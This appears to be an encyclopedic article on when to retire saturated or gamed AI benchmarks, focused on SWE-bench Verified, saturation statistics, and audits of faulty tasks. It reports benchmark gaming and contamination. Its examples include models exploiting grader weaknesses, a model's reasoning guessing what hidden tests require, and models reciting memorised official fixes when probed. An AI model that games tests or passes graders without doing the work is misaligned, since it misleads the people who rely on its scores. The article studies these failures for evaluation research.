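# Retiring an AI benchmark that has been gamed or saturated when no valid replacement exists

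## What benchmarks are for and how they fail

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to test AI systems under the same conditions. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and some also use the scores to judge whether a model has become dangerous. Benchmarks eventually stop being useful, because the best systems all score near the top, have already seen the answers, or get only the flawed questions wrong. Somebody then has to decide whether to stop using the test, and that decision is much easier when a better test is available.

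Benchmarking grew out of a funding problem at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA paid for much of early AI research, but researchers promised things like machine translation within months or years and came nowhere near delivering them. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the agency responded in the late 1980s by setting concrete problems, giving everyone the same public data to build on, and scoring the results on data that the builders had not seen. A well-known later example is MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits that a program must read. Researchers tested new methods on MNIST for some years. Current methods read about 99.87% of the digits correctly, and researchers regard the problem as essentially solved.

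### The parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark has tasks, an answer key or automatic grader, and a score. Tests of language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) often also need a harness, which is the software, tools and limits within which a model takes the test. SWE-bench, a programming test, has all of these parts.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A programmer then writes a change that resolves the issue, often with tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether the program works as it should. The researchers collected about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that modified the project's test files. They then ran the tests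 before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the model receives the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix (438,000 lines on average). It then writes a patch, which is a file of edits to that code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch a patch that fixes the issue but breaks something else. The model resolves a task only if both groups pass, and its score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

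OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a task that works as intended. A user of SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test runs the function on the same expression and checks the result. Any real repair passes, whichever way the model writes it, and nobody has to read the code. But the judgement depends entirely on tests that somebody wrote years earlier for a different purpose.

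A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to open files, search the code and make edits. SWE-bench scores depend heavily on that harness as well as on the model. OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 resolved 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. The maintainers of SWE-bench keep a separate "Bash Only" comparison for people who want to compare the language models themselves.

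SWE-bench Verified became the standard version of SWE-bench. OpenAI had noticed that many of the original tasks were nearly impossible, so in 2024 it hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them. Three developers labelled each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. OpenAI and the original SWE-bench team then published a set of 500 tasks.

### Four uses of one score

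People do at least four things with a number like this, and each use puts different demands on it.

The most familiar use of a benchmark is ranking models. When a developer claims that its new model beats a rival's, only the gap between the two scores matters, provided that it is larger than the noise. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

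Benchmarks can track how fast the whole field is progressing only if their scores mean the same thing from year to year and have room to rise. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. We can't tell from the scores alone whether models were improving more slowly or the test had little room left for higher scores.

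Benchmarks also inform safety decisions. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous abilities, to judge whether a model had reached a "Medium" level of risk from acting autonomously. Evaluators can use such a test as a rule-out test, taking a model's failure as evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability. The worst error in a rule-out test is one that makes a model look weaker than it is, as happens when a grader rejects correct work. OpenAI gave this risk of underestimating models as its reason for rebuilding SWE-bench.

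Screening is the least glamorous use and the least demanding. A team that needs a small, cheap coding model wants to drop the hopeless candidates before it spends time on the rest. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that experienced engineers could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. They argued that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own. If so, a model that resolves a fifth of the tasks while the leaders resolve four fifths is probably a poor choice for such work. Leaked answers hardly weaken that inference, since a model that may have seen the solutions and still cannot produce them is unlikely to do better on fresh problems. (A bad harness does weaken it, as the GPT-4 figures show.)

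So a test can fail for one use and go on serving another. The theory of testing has a word for what is at stake, validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion that people draw from a score. Educational testers generally treat validity as a property of interpretations and uses, as *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) notes, and Freiesleben and Zezulka bring the same idea to AI with a short formula:

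$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

$F$ is a set of models, $M(F)$ is their scores, and $A$ is the set of assumptions needed for those scores to support the inference $I$. The same scores can support many inferences, each with its own assumptions. Inferring that model X is better than model Y takes few assumptions, but inferring that model X could not run a software project unattended takes a great many, including that the tasks resemble such a project and that the harness brought out what the model can do.

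Benchmark builders often leave readers to judge whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues offered any evidence that it does. OpenAI was fairly careful to limit its claim when it gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It called the test unsuitable for measuring progress in autonomous software engineering at the release of the most capable models, given the scores such models had reached by then. This did not rule out using the test for screening.

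### Saturation, gaming and faulty items

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score near its ceiling and can no longer be told apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from stagnation, where the top systems score alike but well below the ceiling, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead and make the test useful again. By an index they built to measure saturation, nearly half of 60 widely used language benchmarks were saturated. They also point out that saturation can be good news. If a test is valid and the systems get nearly everything right, they have mastered the task. MNIST, for example, is now easy but still tests digit reading as well as it ever did.

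Gaming a benchmark means raising a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. A developer can train a model on the test itself, a model can exploit a weakness in the grader, or a company can publish only its most flattering runs. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) cites press reports that Meta tuned its Llama 4 model specifically for conversational benchmarks. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, whether or not anyone put them there deliberately. SWE-bench was vulnerable to contamination from the start because its tasks and their solutions are on public web pages of the kind that developers collect for training. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2024 when it released SWE-bench Verified.

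A faulty item is a task whose wording, answer or grader is wrong, so that correct work can fail or incorrect work can pass. In one of the original SWE-bench tasks, the issue reports only that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the programmers chose in a discussion the model cannot see, so a model could understand the problem perfectly and still fail. Incorrect work that passes is harder to notice, because a patch can pass every test and still introduce a bug.

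Faulty items also lower the error ceiling, the highest score a capable system could be expected to reach honestly. In June 2025 Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were invalid, which puts the error ceiling between 90% and 95%. The headroom of a system at 80%, its distance from the error ceiling, is then 10 to 15 points rather than 20. OpenAI's February 2026 audit found more faulty tasks than that, which leaves even less headroom. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell why scores have plateaued. If scores stop at 85%, the models might be failing valid tasks, or the remaining 15% of tasks might be faulty.

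These failures undermine the conclusions drawn from benchmark scores in different ways. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that together support the most modest conclusion, that a model would do about as well on fresh tasks of the same kind. The test data must be independent of the models, the tasks must be random draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. Contamination breaks the independence. Faulty items can spoil the result even when all the conditions hold, because scores on badly graded tasks accurately predict scores on more badly graded tasks. A saturated test may also meet every condition and score every model accurately, yet be useless for ranking them.

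### Retirement and replacement

Retiring a benchmark means ending its use for a stated purpose, in full or in part. San Joaquin and colleagues call this deprecation. They treat an update as partial deprecation, in which the maintainers keep the sound components and repair or remove the rest, for instance by deleting leaked questions. Full retirement fits a benchmark whose task no longer matters or whose basic assumptions no longer hold. They also want any list of retired benchmarks to depend on the context of use, which follows if a benchmark's validity depends on what it is used for.

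A successor is a test meant to take over a retired benchmark's purpose, and it is valid only once evidence shows that it can. SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of SWE-bench, is an example of such evidence. OpenAI declared that the new set "supersedes" the old one, and GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the old set to 33.2% on the new one. That increase proves little by itself, since the filtering might have removed the hard tasks. OpenAI therefore grouped the tasks by how long a developer would need for them and compared scores within each group. Scores rose within the groups too, most clearly in the two easiest, which held most of the tasks. This is consistent with the removal of impossible tasks and would not result from a shift towards easier tasks alone.

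For several years, when models beat a test, researchers routinely wrote a harder one. GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, is the classic case. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) put human performance on it at 87.1, when the best system score had risen from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in about a year. By early July 2019 the top score was 88.4. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) followed with eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, also got a harder successor. GPT-4 reached 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and most leading models of early to mid 2024 still scored between 86% and 87%. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) raised the number of answer options from four to ten, removed easy and erroneous questions and added harder ones. GPT-4o's score fell to 72.6%, and its lead over GPT-4 Turbo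 grew from one percentage point to nine.

This routine works only if a harder test exists, measures the same thing as the old one, and is checked before the old one stops being informative. SuperGLUE did well on all three. It appeared in spring 2019, when the best GLUE score was still slightly below the human estimate. Its builders had tried every candidate task on people and on a strong model of the day, and had dropped those that were too hard for the people or too easy for the model.

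MMLU-Pro is a more doubtful case. It came about fifteen months after GPT-4's result, and for most of that time the standard exam barely separated the leading models. It also measures something slightly different. Letting GPT-4o reason step by step before answering raised its MMLU-Pro score by 19%, whereas the same technique tended to lower scores on the original MMLU. Because MMLU tested mostly knowledge and MMLU-Pro leans towards reasoning, a model's drop from 87% on the first to 73% on the second reflects both greater difficulty and a change in what is tested. Bean and colleagues ask anyone who reworks a benchmark to report results on both versions and explain what changed, which at least lets readers see that both factors affect the scores.

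Checking a benchmark takes time, and a developer with a model to release may not wait. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding test, because it seemed less contaminated. In July OpenAI withdrew the recommendation and named no other test.

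## How saturation is measured

If the five best models on a coding test score between 77% and 81%, their order might reflect ability or luck in which tasks the test contains. Akhtar and colleagues designed their saturation index to distinguish between these possibilities using public leaderboard scores and the size of the test. They left out human performance because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because models that have all passed the human level can still differ measurably.

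### The saturation index

The calculation starts from the scores of the five best models, $s_1$ (the highest) down to $s_5$. Using fewer models would make the result unstable, and using more would mix current models with outdated ones.

The next step is to estimate the noise. A score is an average over a limited number of questions, and a different set of similar questions would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For a score $s$ on a test with $n$ questions, it is roughly

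$$SE(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the textbook formula. Akhtar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If they had used the actual number of questions, the largest tests would have had tiny standard errors and looked unsaturated almost regardless of the scores.

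Dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap gives the normalised spread $R$. The index $S$ follows from it:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{SE(s_1)^2 + SE(s_5)^2}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index is 1 if the five models have identical scores, and it falls towards 0 as the spread between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues divide this range into five bins and treat the top two as saturated. The right-hand column below shows the spread that corresponds to each bin.

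| Bin | Index $S$ | Spread $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Very high | 0.9 or more | 0.32 or less |

In the usual statistical test, a difference is significant at the 95% level if $R$ is above 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. A benchmark can therefore fall in the "low" bin even though the test does not find a significant difference between its first- and fifth-ranked models.

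### How much depends on one setting

The choice of $\alpha$ matters a great deal. In an invented example, a test has 500 tasks, the best model scores 81%, and the fifth-best scores 77%.

| $\alpha$ | Effective size | Standard error of the gap | $R$ | Index | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 57.5 points | 0.07 | 0.995 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 22.4 | 12.2 points | 0.33 | 0.898 | High |
| 1 | 500 | 2.6 points | 1.55 | 0.089 | Low |

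The same five scores make the benchmark either badly or barely saturated, depending on $\alpha$. But a four-point gap is too small to pass the usual 95% test at any setting. The gap would have to exceed about 24 points at $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 5 points at $\alpha = 1$.

Moving $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the index to the power $\sqrt{n}$, so the largest tests change the most. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, has an index of 0.92 in the study, with top scores between 98.2% and 99.2%. At $\alpha = 1$ its index would be about 0.14. The default $\alpha$ of 0.5 also makes the significance test far too strict. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard expert questions, the first and fifth models are 11.4 points apart, but $R$ is only 1.23, below the significance threshold of 1.96. With the true number of questions, $R$ would be about 8.7, which leaves no reasonable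 doubt that the scores differ.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how their results change with these settings. When they counted the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin. When they changed $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0, 23.3% stayed, and when they changed it to 1, 18.3% stayed. Lowering $\alpha$ can only raise the index, so the 14 benchmarks already in the top bin had to stay there. Those 14 are 23.3% of the 60 benchmarks in the sample, so all the others must have moved up.

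The order of the benchmarks changes much less. The rank correlation between the default and each alternative, where 1 means an identical order, was between 0.88 and 0.92. The index is therefore reasonably good for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are, but whether a single benchmark counts as saturated depends heavily on $\alpha$. The paper describes the bins as summaries and not strict thresholds, which is a reason for caution about retiring tests at a fixed value of the index.

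The index also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the top models are tied well below the ceiling. The formula uses the best score so far in place of a separate estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is always at the "ceiling". LiveBench, a test whose maintainers regularly add new questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, which they could identify only by looking at the scores themselves.

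### What the study found

To choose their benchmarks, the researchers went through 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and current leaderboards, then added some widely cited tests and others to fill gaps, such as multilingual ones. The final set had 60 benchmarks. A team of 23 annotators recorded details such as how old each benchmark was, who wrote the questions and whether the answers were public.

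Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of these reached 0.9. Because the index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, the 29 include tests like LiveBench that models are still far from solving.

When the researchers considered all the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The paper acknowledges that this trend alone is not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation research (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), calls it suggestive without treating it as a law of benchmark ageing. Popular benchmarks were also more saturated, but this link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for age.

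The effect of test size is harder to interpret because test size is part of the formula. If the invented test above had 5,000 tasks instead of 500 and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.90 to 0.71. The formula therefore guarantees some association between large tests and low saturation. This association reflects a real advantage of larger tests, which can detect smaller differences, but it is not independent evidence that they are better built in other ways.

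Most surprisingly, the study detected no benefit from private test sets, whose questions or answers the maintainers keep secret. In a slide presentation of the results, Akhtar and colleagues list the protective effect of private test sets among the myths they consider busted. But the sample contained only four private benchmarks. If privacy made no difference, four benchmarks picked at random from these 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time, so even if all four private ones had been unsaturated, the result would not have met the usual 5% standard on a simple count. The finding is also about clustering at the top. Secrecy protects against leaked answers, but it is unlikely to prevent clustering if models really do get better at the task.

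Tests written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age, but the comparison is uncertain because the groups differed in age overall. Multilingual tests were younger than English-only tests, averaging 33 months old against 49, which may explain why they also looked more durable.

### Comparing models on the same questions

The index treats two models as if they had taken two separate tests. In fact they answer the same questions, and this makes it possible to detect smaller differences. For the difference between models $A$ and $B$, the standard error is

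$$SE(A-B)^2 = SE(A)^2 + SE(B)^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that this is likely even for unrelated models, because question difficulty is partly shared across models. The unpaired formula leaves the term out and so overstates the noise. If two models are perfectly correlated, the term could reduce the variance of the difference to zero, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025).

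In the invented test with 500 tasks, the best model solves 405 and the fifth-best solves 385. Suppose that both solve the same 356 tasks, the best model alone solves another 49, and the fifth-best alone solves another 29. Only these last 78 tasks help show which model is better, because the two models have the same result on all the others. If the models were equally good, the 78 should split about evenly between them. A split at least as uneven as 49 to 29 would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so the difference now passes the usual test, which it failed before.

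That amount of agreement is typical. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the paired test needed 2.15 times fewer questions than the unpaired formula, at the median. The gain ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 times. (At the bottom of that range, the four-point gap in the example would still be too small.)

Ranking five models means comparing ten pairs, which makes a fluke much more likely. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by ten, and the 3% result above then fails. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) handles all the models in one calculation. In a trial with six openly available models and 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, claims that one model beat another held up only when the analysis accounted for both the shared questions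 and the number of comparisons. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) instead includes the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than a noise threshold. This uses every pair rather than just the first and fifth models, but it is crude when few models have taken the test, because three models make only three pairs.

Akhtar and colleagues could not have paired models' results using leaderboard totals alone, because a total does not record which questions a model solved. Leaderboards would need to publish results for each question, or at least the paired differences and correlations that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends reporting. This would take far less work than writing a new test. It would also leave the questions and grading unchanged, so the scores would keep their meaning.

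Paired comparison is limited near the maximum score because too few problems still distinguish the models. On MATH-500, the best model solves 496 of the 500 problems and the fifth-best solves 491. The evidence for a difference is strongest if the best model solves everything the other does, plus five more. Even then, if two models were equally good and differed on five problems, one of them would solve all five about 6% of the time.

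### Mastery and lost resolution

A high saturation index can mean either that models have mastered the task or that the test can no longer detect differences that still exist between them. Akhtar and colleagues want the benchmark revised or expanded only in the second case.

Evidence of mastery has to come from outside the index. Top scores should be close to the maximum possible given the faulty questions, the test should be a valid measure of the ability in question, and models should do well on every part of it. An overall score of 95% can hide a serious weakness if hard cases make up only 5% of the questions, so the study recommends reporting results for separate skills. Scores on MATH-500 easily meet the first condition, but the annotators recorded contamination as a known problem, so the scores could reflect mastery of this kind of maths or some memory of the answers. Of the 60 benchmarks,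 40 had documented quality problems.

When scores cluster well below 100%, models may only be stuck for now. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. But some plateaus may be permanent. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that many tasks have a maximum reliability because the prompt does not contain enough information to determine the right answer. Adding details can fix a vague request for a program, but not a request for a moving poem, since readers disagree about what is moving.

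Majumdar applied the saturation index to tests of coding, maths, question answering and writing. The saturated maths tests all had nearly perfect top scores. Most of the writing tests had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one showed high saturation. Two question-answering tests with ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC, showed the same pattern. These results fit his theory, but wrong answer keys or models that are still weak at writing could also explain them.

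Ulurmak and Kurban note that a saturated test may still work as a coarse filter even though it no longer ranks the top models reliably. Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation worst on a benchmark with known validity problems, because it creates false confidence that a question about a capability has been settled.

### Attempts to revive saturated tests

Some researchers have tried to get more information out of the old questions by weighting them differently. *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks* (Etzine, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gives hard questions more weight. A small model, Mistral 7B, answers every question twice, once normally and once with the question and its correct answer included among the examples in the prompt. GPT-4 judges whether the reasoning is sound. Each question falls into one of 16 groups, depending on whether the answer was right and the reasoning sound in each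 attempt. An optimiser then gives each group a weight between 0.1 and 2, with higher weights for groups on which models' scores differ more.

On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, the new scoring widened the relative gap between the weakest and the best model from 17% to about 46%. Mistral 7B's score fell from 79% to 46%, and GPT-4o's from 95% to 86%. Most of the new separation is between a weak model and the strong ones. The new scoring also separated Mixtral 8x22B and an older version of GPT-4, which had tied at 92%. But GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and that older GPT-4 spanned about three points under both the original and the new scoring. On MMLU, the overall scores hardly changed.

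The wider gaps also come with more noise. In the published weights, 159 of the 1,166 ARC-Challenge questions (14%) carry about 72% of the total weight, which by a standard approximation makes the weighted test about as precise as an ordinary test with 290 questions. Because the optimiser searches for groups of questions on which models differ, it will pick up accidental differences along with real ones. Questions with wrong answer keys are a particular risk, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong even when the prompt contains the official answer. Questions that the small model failed both times, with unsound reasoning each time, received the maximum weight. Etzine and colleagues do not check the new rankings against any outside measure of ability.

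*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the questions and the models' answers but replaces the grader. For each question, a language model (GPT-5.5) sorts the answers of eight strong models into rough tiers. The answers then compete in a knockout tournament, and in each match GPT-5.5 votes on a fixed list of principles, such as correctness and clarity. After each round, it adds more detailed criteria to a checklist, so later matches between good answers are decided on finer points.

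The researchers tried this on HumanEval (short programming problems), GSM8K (school maths), MMLU and BFCL-v2 (calling software tools). The resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.83 to 1.00 with those from comparing every pair of answers, and the winner was the same on all four tests. SEAL needed about 12 calls to the judge per question instead of 28. This is good evidence that the tournament is an efficient shortcut, but weak evidence that the ranking is right, because GPT-5.5 was the judge in both procedures and any bias it has would appear in both. Ulurmak and Kurban list several such biases, including a preference for longer answers, certain formatting and the output of related models, and warn that agreement between model judges does not validate them.

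Regrading did not always spread the models out. On BFCL-v2 the average separation shrank to 0.80 times the original, and to 0.64 times when the judge compared every pair. GSM8K had the largest increase, 10.5 times, but its rankings from full pairwise judging correlated at −0.57 with the original accuracy rankings. The accuracies ranged only from 96.0% to 97.8%, so the original order was probably mostly noise. Still, GPT-5 had nearly the best accuracy and came seventh of eight in the tournament. When almost every answer is correct, the judge has to decide by the remaining principles, which for GSM8K are sound reasoning, completeness and clarity. For HumanEval they include readable code, and for MMLU, helpfulness and style.

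These may be worth measuring, but a maths test graded partly on clarity is a different test. Like a new benchmark, it needs its own evidence that a higher rank means a better model. Chen and colleagues themselves caution that a wider spread does not show that the ranking is valid.

The refined checklists contain some concrete criteria for correctness. For a HumanEval problem that requires a function to check that its inputs are integers, the criterion in SEAL's starting checklist was only whether a program handled details that the tests did not cover, which barely separated the candidates. One criterion in the refined checklist was whether the program rejects 3.0, which Python does not store as an integer. If a benchmark's own tests do not already cover a point like this, its maintainers could add an ordinary automated test for it instead of having a language model judge every answer.

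## How gaming and faulty questions are found

Saturation measures count every grade as valid. If a grader rejects a correct patch, or a model passes a task because it memorized the answer, the leaderboard shows an ordinary failure or success. To find such mistakes, reviewers have to read the tasks and the models' work, and determine what the models had learned before the test. OpenAI did much of this for SWE-bench Verified before abandoning the benchmark in February 2026.

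### Reading the tasks that models fail

OpenAI chose which tasks to inspect by running o3, one of its older reasoning models, 64 times and selecting the 138 of 500 tasks (27.6%) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and if one of them flagged a problem, another team checked it. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

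| Finding | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict about how the code is written | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests for requirements missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault | 40.6% | 56 |

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that are too strict. A user filed an issue saying that pylint's tool for drawing diagrams of a program's structure ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, though the issue never mentions it. A model that repairs the diagrams without a function of that name fails the task because the import fails.

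A task about the SymPy function `nthroot_mod` is an example of missing requirements. The function solves equations of the form $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$, meaning that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. A user reported that it missed the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$. The original programmer fixed this bug and two others in the same change. The hidden tests cover all three bugs, but the model is given only the one report. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

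All 82 faulty tasks had passed the developers' review in 2024. An over-strict test is probably hard to spot just by reading it. The `get_annotation` test, for example, looks harmless until someone solves the problem a different way and fails the test.

A check that takes less work is to run the official solution through the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes doing this with ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which a model has to rebuild an existing program. (A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model.) Anthropic dropped 34 tasks because the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. This check catches broken or unreliable tests, but it could not have caught the faults in SWE-bench Verified, where every official patch passes. The programmers wrote the tests to go with those patches, so the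 patch that introduced the name `get_annotation` will always pass a test that requires it.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that gave o3 trouble, not to the whole benchmark. o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks, so their tests accept at least one solution that a model can find. But those tests may also accept incorrect code. That would make a task easier to pass and less likely to appear in a sample of failures, so an audit of failed tasks is a poor way to find incorrect solutions that passed.

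### Reading the work that models pass

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study of AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, ranging from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

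The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They said whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project) and, if not, why. METR also included 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore reported each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of the rate for human patches. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model scored 50%.

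Even on this more generous scale, models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader (standard error 2.7 points). The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The scores were again about half the grader's.

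The share of wrong passes must be smaller than the half that maintainers rejected, because they rejected some patches only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which SWE-bench was never meant to grade. A pass was wrong only if the patch failed to fix the issue or broke something else. The maintainers found both failures among the patches that had passed.

The models also had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and try again. METR warns against reading a score of 60% as the ability to resolve 60% of real issues, but does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The difference between the automated grades and the maintainers' decisions becomes large when researchers turn scores into a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people need) at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet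 4.5, the time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the automated grades and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because few tasks in the benchmark are long.

METR's study gives weaker grounds for doubting the trend in scores than for doubting their level. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but the standard error was 5.5 points. The difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that held the record when they were released.

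Bad patches pass partly because SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in the files that the original programmer changed. Brand and Denain cite researchers who ran a project's full set of tests and found that some AI-written patches broke other parts of it. Adding tests would catch more of these patches, but Brand and Denain point out that it can also make a task harder or even impossible, if only the official patch can satisfy the new tests. A maintainer who adds tests to remove wrong passes can easily create another problem like `get_annotation`.

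### Probing for remembered answers

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the statements that Django had perhaps added such a setting around version 4.1 or 4.2 and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Its training data evidently included information about later versions of Django.

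This case is convincing, but the other 30 are harder to interpret. A model that solves an "almost impossible" task may have memorized the answer, or the task may have been easier than the reviewers thought.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the official patch and the tests. It then had 15 turns to elicit details that the other model should not have been able to produce, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer. Staff also read the examples that OpenAI published.

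All three models reproduced at least part of an official fix. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a Django task's description and produced the official fix, including the exact condition that the programmers had added. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of another Django task and reproduced details of the description word for word, along with the corrected pattern for checking usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted the code and its comment exactly.

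The Astropy example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude quoted code that the fix removed. The fix consisted of deleting seven lines, which were already public and which any model taking the test can read in the codebase it receives. The reply shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, which is much less useful in the test than remembering a solution.

The probing shows that contamination exists but not how common it is, because GPT-5 had the answers and searched for the most revealing replies. OpenAI claims only that each model had been exposed to at least some of the tasks. The probing also doesn't show that a model uses memorized material when it takes the test normally, without being coaxed. The method is better suited to comparing benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete official patch word for word.

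Anthropic checked submitted patches for signs of memorisation. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public, a Claude-based auditor compared every patch with the official one and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the official patch. The auditor looked for signs such as identical comments and was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate automatic check searched for copied comments. If either check flagged even one attempt by any model in the comparison, Anthropic marked the task as possibly memorised.

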